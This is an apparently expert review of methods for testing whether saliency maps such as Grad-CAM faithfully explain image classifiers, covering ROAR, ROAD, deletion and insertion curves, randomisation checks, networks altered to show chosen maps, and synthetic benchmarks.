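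The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and a ranking in the worst possible order, with the useless features above the useful ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only useless features were being removed, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

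In ROAR tests on ImageNet and two smaller datasets of birds and food, removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy after retraining less than removing random pixels did. This held at every share of pixels removed, from 10% to 90%. All three methods had seemed to work when pixels were deleted without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, did no better. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the maps before averaging did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but this showed little difference between the methods.

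### What a retrained network can and cannot show

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. They also accept that accuracy may stay high because other pixels carry the same information. For example, if a classifier recognises zebras only by their stripes, a faithful map marks the stripes. A network retrained on images without the stripes can learn to use body shape instead, in which case the map scores poorly even though it is faithful.

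*GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. The paper adapts ROAR to contrastive maps by dividing the classes into pairs, removing from each image the pixels that favour its class over the other in the pair, and then training a classifier to tell the two apart. This version at least tests whether a map identifies what separates two classes, though in the data rather than in a particular network.

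In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) use a two-pixel example to show that a map can get a perfect ROAR score without being faithful to the network. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label always equals the first pixel. Some networks rely on the first pixel and others on the second, and a faithful map marks the one its network relies on. ROAR penalises this map whenever it marks the second pixel, because the first one still reveals the label. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets a perfect score because removing that pixel destroys all information about the label.

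Their general argument uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal without access to its source cannot add information about the source. If $A$ is the map, $\tilde A$ the same map after blurring, $X$ the picture and $Z$ the network and method that produced the map, then

$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. A blurred map therefore cannot reveal more about the network than the original. If blurring improves the score, the improvement must come from something else.

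In their experiments, blurring usually improved the score. They made 81 comparisons, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map or control, and three shares of removed pixels. Gaussian blurring lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them, and a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby did so in 74. Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons are not independent, but the direction is clear. Only Grad-CAM had mixed results, probably because its enlarged grid is already smooth.

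The shape of the removed area explains much of this. Song and colleagues compared removing random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same total area on the bird dataset CUB-200. The table shows accuracy after retraining, in percent.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

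Neither order depends on the network, yet they differ by 43 points at 50%. A retrained network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it can't recover a bird's head that lies entirely inside a removed rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore reflect how compact the removed areas were, which casts some doubt on the original rankings.

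Smoothness also affects how to read Grad-CAM's good results. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found Grad-CAM among the best methods in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. The test required 120 training runs (eight methods, five shares of pixels and three repetitions), so the paper did not attempt it on ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that Grad-CAM and extremal masks slightly outperformed the paper's own method on CIFAR-10, but that method did about as well as the other two once its maps were smoothed. Larger gaps are harder to attribute to smoothness alone, such as those for guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, where accuracy in the same test did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

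### Filling the holes from their surroundings

Replacing pixels with a fixed colour can also reveal the class through the shape of the removed region, and retraining makes this worse. If a map marks the outline of a bird, the grey hole is shaped like a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tests this by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone and finds that they do reveal the class. A map that outlines the object perfectly can therefore get a poor ROAR score, because accuracy stays high after the object's pixels are removed.

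The paper's alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to see. Its noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Since some neighbours are also missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that the filled area does not stand out as too smooth.

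With fixed-colour filling, the ranking of methods could change depending on whether the experimenters removed the most or least important pixels first. The two rankings agreed much better with the new filling. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips it and scores the original network. This saves nearly all the computation and avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different network.

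ROAD still favours smooth maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, Gaussian blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. The way ROAD fills in removed pixels probably contributes, since averaging the neighbours restores an isolated pixel almost exactly but turns a large hole into a featureless patch. Removing pixels according to a compact map therefore destroys more information than following a scattered one, regardless of what either map reveals about the network.

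### How little some scores separate

Two studies applied nearly the same tests to small convolutional networks, with very different results. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a network with about 290,000 parameters to recognise 12 healthy and diseased conditions of three crops. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a similar network on 38 hand signs. Both studies compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 test pictures.

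| Measure | Crops, Grad-CAM | Crops, Grad-CAM++ | Crops, random | Signs, Grad-CAM | Signs, Grad-CAM++ | Signs, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.225 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average drop, % (lower is better) | 41.5 | 61.6 | – | 53.7 | 97.4 | – |
| Increase in confidence, % (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.0 | – | 7.5 | 0.5 | – |

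Mandal and colleagues report an insertion area of 0.932 when pixels are restored in the order set by the saliency maps, and 0.902 when the order is random. They conclude from the gap that the highlighted region is sufficient for the decision. But the random figure comes from only 50 pictures, and they report no error margins for a difference of 0.02 to 0.03. In a separate test, the network kept more than 90% accuracy at four of five levels of blurring, so the blurred starting picture may already contain much of the evidence. That would leave the maps little room to improve on a random order.

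Random order clearly beat the maps on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame, so removing a compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible. That is plausible, and random removal also disturbs the texture everywhere at once. Removing scattered pixels can therefore be a very strong control without retraining, although it is a weak one after retraining. Mandal and colleagues consider insertion and average drop more informative for such pictures and say the maps do better than the control on both, but they report no average drop for the control. The difference in increase in confidence, 0.5% against 0%, is one picture out of 200.

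The hand-sign results show that the tests can separate a map from chance when the evidence covers a small part of the picture. Even then, a map can score well on some measures and badly on another. Grad-CAM++ was clearly better than random on deletion and insertion, but keeping only the region it highlighted reduced the network's confidence by 97.4%. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute this to its compact maps, which leave out parts of the hand that the network also used.

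A random control should be as coarse as the map it is compared with. For a Grad-CAM map on a 14 by 14 grid, shuffling the cells before enlarging the grid is fairer than shuffling 50,000 individual pixels, because the removed areas are then similar in size to those the map removes. Without such a control, a good score may only show that the map consists of large patches.

### A map for the wrong class as a control

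Comparing a map with even a fair random control does not show whether the map is specific to its class. Petsiuk and colleagues scored only the most probable class of each ImageNet picture, and many later studies do the same. Any map that finds the main object can then do well, as in the single-patch masking test. Ahmed and Syfullah examined five misclassified signs, and in each one the maps for the true class and the predicted class highlighted the same hand. Either map would probably beat a random order on deletion.

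A class-swapped control tests whether the score reflects class-specificity. The experimenter orders the pixels by the map for a different class but still measures the probability of the target class. If the swapped map scores as well as the target's own map, the score is not evidence of class-specificity.

The table illustrates the effect with exact deletion areas for the zebra and elephant network when covering a cell sets its responses to zero. The contrast maps come from subtracting the other animal's logit, and the random row gives the average over all six possible deletion orders.

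| Map that sets the order | Order of removal | Area for "zebra" | Area for "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM for "elephant" | zebra, elephant, grass | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Contrast map for "zebra" | zebra, grass, elephant | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Contrast map for "elephant" | elephant, grass, zebra | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Random | – | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The CAM for "elephant" beats the random order on deletion for "zebra", the most probable class, because it also removes the zebra first. For "elephant", its own class, it does worse than random. Scoring only the top class would miss this failure. The contrast maps pass the swapped control in both directions, with areas of 0.24 against 0.88 for "zebra" and 0.07 against 0.67 for "elephant".

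The CAM fails here partly because it explains the logit while the test measures the probability. When the elephant logit is the score, the CAM's pixel order is the best of the six. A fair test therefore has to use the output that the map is meant to explain, and a study of class-specific evidence should include classes other than the top one. Another check is relative confidence drop, which subtracts the confidence lost by the most similar class from the confidence lost by the target class.

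### Breast scans and the choice of replacement

Seemingly technical choices can matter as much as the choice of method. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied this on breast MRI scans that a network sorts into no lesion, benign or malignant. The network is a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, and it classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. They compared seven methods, removing patches in steps of 5% and using four replacements: black, white, the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations. The black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans.

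The table shows deletion areas for some of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients.

| Method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
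| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did worse than random. With attention masking, both beat it, Grad-CAM by 0.176 and HiResCAM by 0.095. The black patches probably looked so unlike a scan that the model's confidence collapsed regardless of their order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The two best methods change places, but the differences between them are well within the margins of error. There is stronger evidence that the replacement affects how far the methods' scores are from those of the random order. Convolutional networks have no direct equivalent of attention masking, so anyone testing them has to choose a replacement value.

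The ranking also depended on which part of the curve was measured. Over the first 30% of the steps, Gradient Attention Rollout had the lowest deletion area, at 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117. On the full insertion curve, Grad-CAM led by 0.637 to 0.621. The error margins again overlap.

Their comparison of class-specific and class-agnostic maps comes close to a class-swapped control. To make the class-agnostic maps, they averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which means that much of its advantage came from class information. HiResCAM's area barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. For Grad-SAM, another method based on attention and gradients, the class-agnostic version was slightly better, at 0.403 against 0.412. All the class-agnostic maps still beat the random order,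 so beating chance on this test doesn't show that a map is class-specific.

Poolpol and colleagues note that patch size and the choice between scoring the predicted class and the true one can also affect the result, but they do not measure these effects. The scored class could matter a great deal here, because the predicted and true classes differ for about 43% of the test scans. When the network classifies a malignant scan as benign, removing the patches highlighted by a faithful map for "benign" should lower the probability of "benign" and may well raise that of "malignant". Patch size determines whether a step removes a whole lesion or leaves enough of it to recognise.

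Eshghi and colleagues call the evaluation of class activation maps fragmented, and their review compares scores only when the protocols match. The breast scans show why this caution is reasonable even when scores have the same name.

### When the networks differ as well

A deletion curve depends on the network as much as on the map, which complicates comparisons between networks. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained networks so that their Grad-CAM maps would match the outlines of objects, and compared them with networks trained to match rougher regions from another model. Averaged over six architectures and three datasets, the area under the curve was 39% lower for the first group when the top pixels were removed and 35.3% higher when they were inserted. The researchers interpreted this as more faithful attention. But the training also changed the networks, perhaps including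 how they respond to black pixels, and the curves cannot separate that from a change in how well the maps describe the networks. Removing and inserting pixels in random order for each network would have helped separate the two.

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, examined whether explanations become more faithful as a network improves. They trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on ten 80-class subsets of ImageNet and chose three subsets for analysis. They took ten checkpoints from each of the nine training runs on those three subsets, giving 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They applied Grad-CAM and CRAFT, a method that breaks feature maps into recurring concepts and estimates how much each concept contributes to the prediction.

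Faithfulness correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy for either method on any of the three architectures. A further test of CRAFT removed the most important concepts first, with and without retraining, and measured the area over the curve, where higher is better. Both areas rose clearly with accuracy for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny but stayed low for VGG16.

Göller and colleagues conclude that the more complex architectures give more faithful explanations as training progresses. Their evidence comes entirely from CRAFT and from two of the three measures. They tested Grad-CAM only with faithfulness correlation, which showed no such improvement. The areas over the curve may also have risen simply because the networks became more accurate. A network with 10% accuracy usually gives the right class a low probability, so removing concepts can't lower that probability by much, and the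 area has more room to grow as the network improves. This can't be the whole explanation, because VGG16 also became more accurate and its scores did not rise.

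## Testing maps on randomised networks and on networks with known evidence

Unlike deletion and insertion tests, which change the picture, randomisation tests keep the picture and destroy what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that an edge detector, which involves no network, can produce images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They reasoned that a map cannot be explaining what the network learned if it stays the same when the network's weights are randomised.

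### Random weights and random labels

The first test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the new map with the original. The main version starts at the output layer and randomises one more layer or block at a time until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained.

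In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The network can do this only by memorising each picture's label, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that explains how pictures relate to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

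"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, by structural similarity, and by similarity of edge directions. The gradient passed both the test with random weights and the test with shuffled training labels. The paper also counts Grad-CAM as passing, and its maps became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights became random. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still marked most of the digit.

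With Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomised. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost immediately when they were included. Multiplying by the image preserves some of its structure in the map even when the gradients are random. For example, if four pixels have values of 0, 0, 5 and 8, the random gradients (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) give products of (0, 0, 5, −8) and (0, 0, 5, 8), which differ only in one sign.

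Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test also depends on the measure used. Measured by structural similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

Passing a weight-randomisation check shows only that the map depends on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, and they are especially weak evidence of class discrimination. A program that always returned the CAM for the network's top class, regardless of the class requested, would pass as easily as CAM. A failure can be more informative. The rank-one theorem predicts that the z-plus rule will fail, because randomising the top layers changes only the signal that enters the lower layers, where most of the difference disappears.

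### The choice of task

A trained network and a random one may also produce similar maps because both maps are reasonable. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a faithful map of the trained network should mark the digit, and a random network also responds mainly to the digit. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which pictures the test uses.

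They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map differs from a random network's. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. The guided backpropagation map for an intact digit now differed clearly from that of a random network. In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

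The third task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The label always came from the picture in one group of classes, which included espresso, and the other picture was irrelevant. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Both methods marked only the espresso for this network, but they marked both pictures for a random network and for the original pretrained one.

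These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and tested only two methods. They also did not test whether the map changes with the chosen class. "Baboon" was not a possible answer in the pair task, and a map for "banana" might have marked the espresso just as clearly. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding that guided backpropagation shows which parts of a picture reach the upper layers, whatever the class.

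### What randomising the top layers leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with two conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in tests that randomised the network from the top, but they clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

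One reason is that the similarity measure rewards noise. Structural similarity compares two maps patch by patch and multiplies two factors, one for the average values in the patches and one for their patterns. If the patches have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and covariance $q_{12}$, and $k$ is a small constant, the factor for the patterns is

$$\frac{2q_{12}+k}{v_1+v_2+k}.$$

Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, so that this factor is 0.5, ignoring the constant. Adding independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map leaves the covariance at 0.5 but raises both variances to 4, so the factor falls to 0.125. The maps now seem much more sensitive to the weights, although only the noise has changed. Binder and colleagues prove that a map of pure noise, which has no covariance with anything, gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise,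 which gives gradient maps an advantage in this test.

The other reason is that a network with random top layers still has trained lower layers. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave out the lake before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to stay influential. For a single unit with random weights, Binder and colleagues put an upper bound of about 3% on the probability that a set of weak inputs outweighs an equally large set of inputs at least ten times as strong.

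The zebra and elephant network shows the same effect. If random numbers from a normal distribution replace the weights for "elephant", the zebra's cell still has a larger absolute CAM value than the elephant's in about 89% of draws, because the responses in the zebra's cell are stronger.

When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones because skip connections carried much of the signal past that layer. The LRP map barely changed, which was appropriate given how similar the logits were.

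Binder and colleagues conclude, on strong evidence, that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. The contradiction with the blurring test is weaker evidence in favour of guided backpropagation. That method also did well when Gu and colleagues masked the most relevant patch, even though its maps hardly change with the class.

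### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The first averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

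Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of map values in bin $i$ of a histogram. A higher $q$ is better, assuming that a random network should produce a less orderly map.

Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The complexity test ranked guided backpropagation above both, reversing the original order. All the methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that they all pass the yes-or-no version of the test.

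They also measured how reliable the tests are, on a scale from 0 to 1, by checking whether the scores stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. One of the repaired tests scored highest in all 16 settings, but many of the differences were within the margin of error, and no test scored above 0.74. In some settings, the complexity test ranked Grad-CAM slightly below random noise. The histogram also doesn't record where the values are, so if randomisation moved a peak from the zebra to the elephant without changing its height, the score would be zero.

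The result of a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in map of a vision transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its original after randomisation, which alone would suggest that the map failed the test. But the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where they peak.

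*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses one minus the absolute correlation, so a map with all its signs reversed scores as unchanged. This would be a serious error for contrastive maps, because reversing (−18, 9, 0) turns evidence for the elephant into evidence for the zebra.

The order in which layers are randomised can matter as much as the measure. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to a masking method that explains why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. At the fourth layer, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.02 when layers were randomised from the top down, −0.18 when they were randomised from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomised.

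*GNN-VIEW* (2026), on weather models, compares the maps of random networks with the trained network's map and adds two useful controls by also comparing them with each other and with the input. These controls show how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone. The original test is still used, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites its shortcomings and treats the test's results on VGG16 only as a complementary diagnostic.

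### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Even a perfect randomisation test could not show whether a map marks the right place. That requires knowing which parts of the image the network uses, and one way to know is to design the network so that it cannot use some of them. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG16 that cannot use the bottom of the image. They removed the last max pooling layer and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows of cells to the first dense layer.

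Cells higher up still respond to some of the pixels below them, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, have no effect on the network's output. The network still classified images reasonably well, with 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block.

They tested it on 100 pictures made by placing one photograph above another of the same kind of animal, and on 100 generated pictures of stacked animals. In both sets, one animal was mostly in the blind area. They divided the Euclidean norm of the map's values in that area by the norm over the whole picture. The correct score is 0, and a uniform map would score about 49%.

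| Method | Spliced pictures, % | Generated pictures, % |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the methods that failed give each channel a single weight, so they mark the lower animal for the same reason that Grad-CAM marked the disconnected pictures in DiFull. HiResCAM again avoids the error, but its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, including a large area that can still partly affect the network's output through the receptive fields of higher cells.

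Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in a small random network with the lower half disconnected and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the picture is not black. This result is weaker than it may seem, because at random initialisation the weighted sum of the channels is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average has to be positive.

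The experiment with the trained network is better evidence, but an ordinary network has no such wall. An unmodified VGG16 can still give the cells of a channel very different weights, so it can have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a ResNet with global average pooling, every cell of a channel has the same weight, so this error cannot occur at the last convolutional layer.

### Networks altered to show a chosen map

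In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) altered VGG16 so that Grad-CAM shows whatever map they choose. They added a channel containing the chosen map, with very large values, to the last convolutional layer, made its gradient large too, and cancelled the channel's effect on the output.

The zebra and elephant network needs only one extra channel for this. The channel's responses are always 0, 0 and 300, whatever the picture, and its weight is 10 for every class. Its mean is 100, so it adds 1,000 to each logit, and a new bias of −1,000 cancels that addition. The logits are still 10, 7 and 4, but the CAM for "elephant" is now (12, 9, 3,000), which marks the grass. The map still shows what each cell contributes, but it leaves out the bias that cancels the largest contribution.

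Viering and colleagues used this kind of change to make Grad-CAM show a smiley face for every picture. The changed network's accuracy on ImageNet was 71.594%, compared with 71.592% for the original, and the difference came from rounding.

A map that never changes is easy to notice, so they also built a version whose map varies arbitrarily with the picture. This version adds to the logits a sawtooth function that rises steeply but drops back to zero before it reaches 0.01, so its gradient is very large while its effect on the output is negligible. In a final version, the maps are normal unless the picture contains a particular sticker, in which case Grad-CAM marks the sticker. Accuracy was again the same as the original network's, with and without stickers.

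Contrasting two classes would remove the added map in the last two versions, because those versions add the same amount to every logit. The contrast can fail when the added amount differs between classes. If the extra channel in the example had a weight of 10 for "elephant" alone, with a bias of −1,000 for that class, the map of "elephant" minus "zebra" would be (−18, 9, 3,000). Covering the grass in the picture would expose the trick, since the channel does not depend on the pixels and the output would stay the same.

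Viering and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM is useful for normally trained networks and was not designed to resist tampering. Their attack also changes the architecture, which anyone inspecting the code could notice. They expected attacks without such changes to be possible, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite later work that makes Grad-CAM unreliable just by fine-tuning the weights. These attacks show that good accuracy and a plausible map are not enough to trust a network from an unknown source, though they don't show how often training produces a misleading map by accident.

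### Artificial pictures with known evidence

Synthetic benchmarks control the pictures instead of the network. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, so the parts that can identify it are known. The software can also render the same bird without one of these parts, such as its beak. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so these pictures are not unfamiliar to the network in the way that pictures with pixels removed are.

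The test of target sensitivity chooses two species that each share exactly two parts with the bird in the picture, with no part shared by both. Suppose the first shares its beak and feet, and the second its wings and tail. The map for the first species should give more weight to the beak and feet than the map for the second does, and less weight to the wings and tail. The test uses only pictures in which removing the parts confirms that the network treats them as evidence for the species that shares them.

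A second test removes each part in turn and checks whether the map ranks the parts by how much the logit changes. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Method | Target sensitivity, VGG16 | Target sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Ranking of parts, VGG16 | Ranking of parts, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
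| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| RISE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Grad-CAM usually followed the class, but less reliably on ResNet-50, possibly because the coarser grid blurs small parts together. Taking absolute values made Integrated Gradients less sensitive to the class on both networks, which suggests that negative values help show which parts do not belong to the class. The maps were much worse at ranking parts by importance. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.1, so a map can respond to the class and still be a poor guide to which part matters most.

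Target sensitivity depends only on which of two values is larger, so two maps that look identical could get a perfect score from tiny differences in the right direction. In the few cases that Hesse and colleagues checked, retraining a network changed the score by up to 0.07, so small gaps between methods are uninformative. They acknowledge that their pictures do not represent natural images and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on real photographs.

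CLEVR-XAI uses questions instead of classes. Its 10,000 rendered scenes each contain 3 to 10 simple objects, and a network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 simple questions, the correct region is the single object the question is about. One score is the share of the map's total that falls on this object. The other is the number of the map's k highest pixels that lie on the object, where k is the object's size in pixels. Both scores assume that the network uses only the target object, although it might reasonably compare the sphere with other objects to decide whether it is tiny.

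*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* argues that questions test selectivity more fairly than classes do. A question changes how the network processes the picture, whereas an ordinary ImageNet classifier computes the same features for every class and separates the classes only at the end. It therefore suggests that class discrimination may be a slightly overstated goal for such classifiers, but a justified one for networks trained to recognise several classes in a picture.

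The same difference limits what FunnyBirds can show about ImageNet classifiers. When a bird is missing parts, its training label divides the probability equally among all the species it could still be. This teaches the network to treat a single part as evidence for several classes, which ordinary training with one label per picture does not require.
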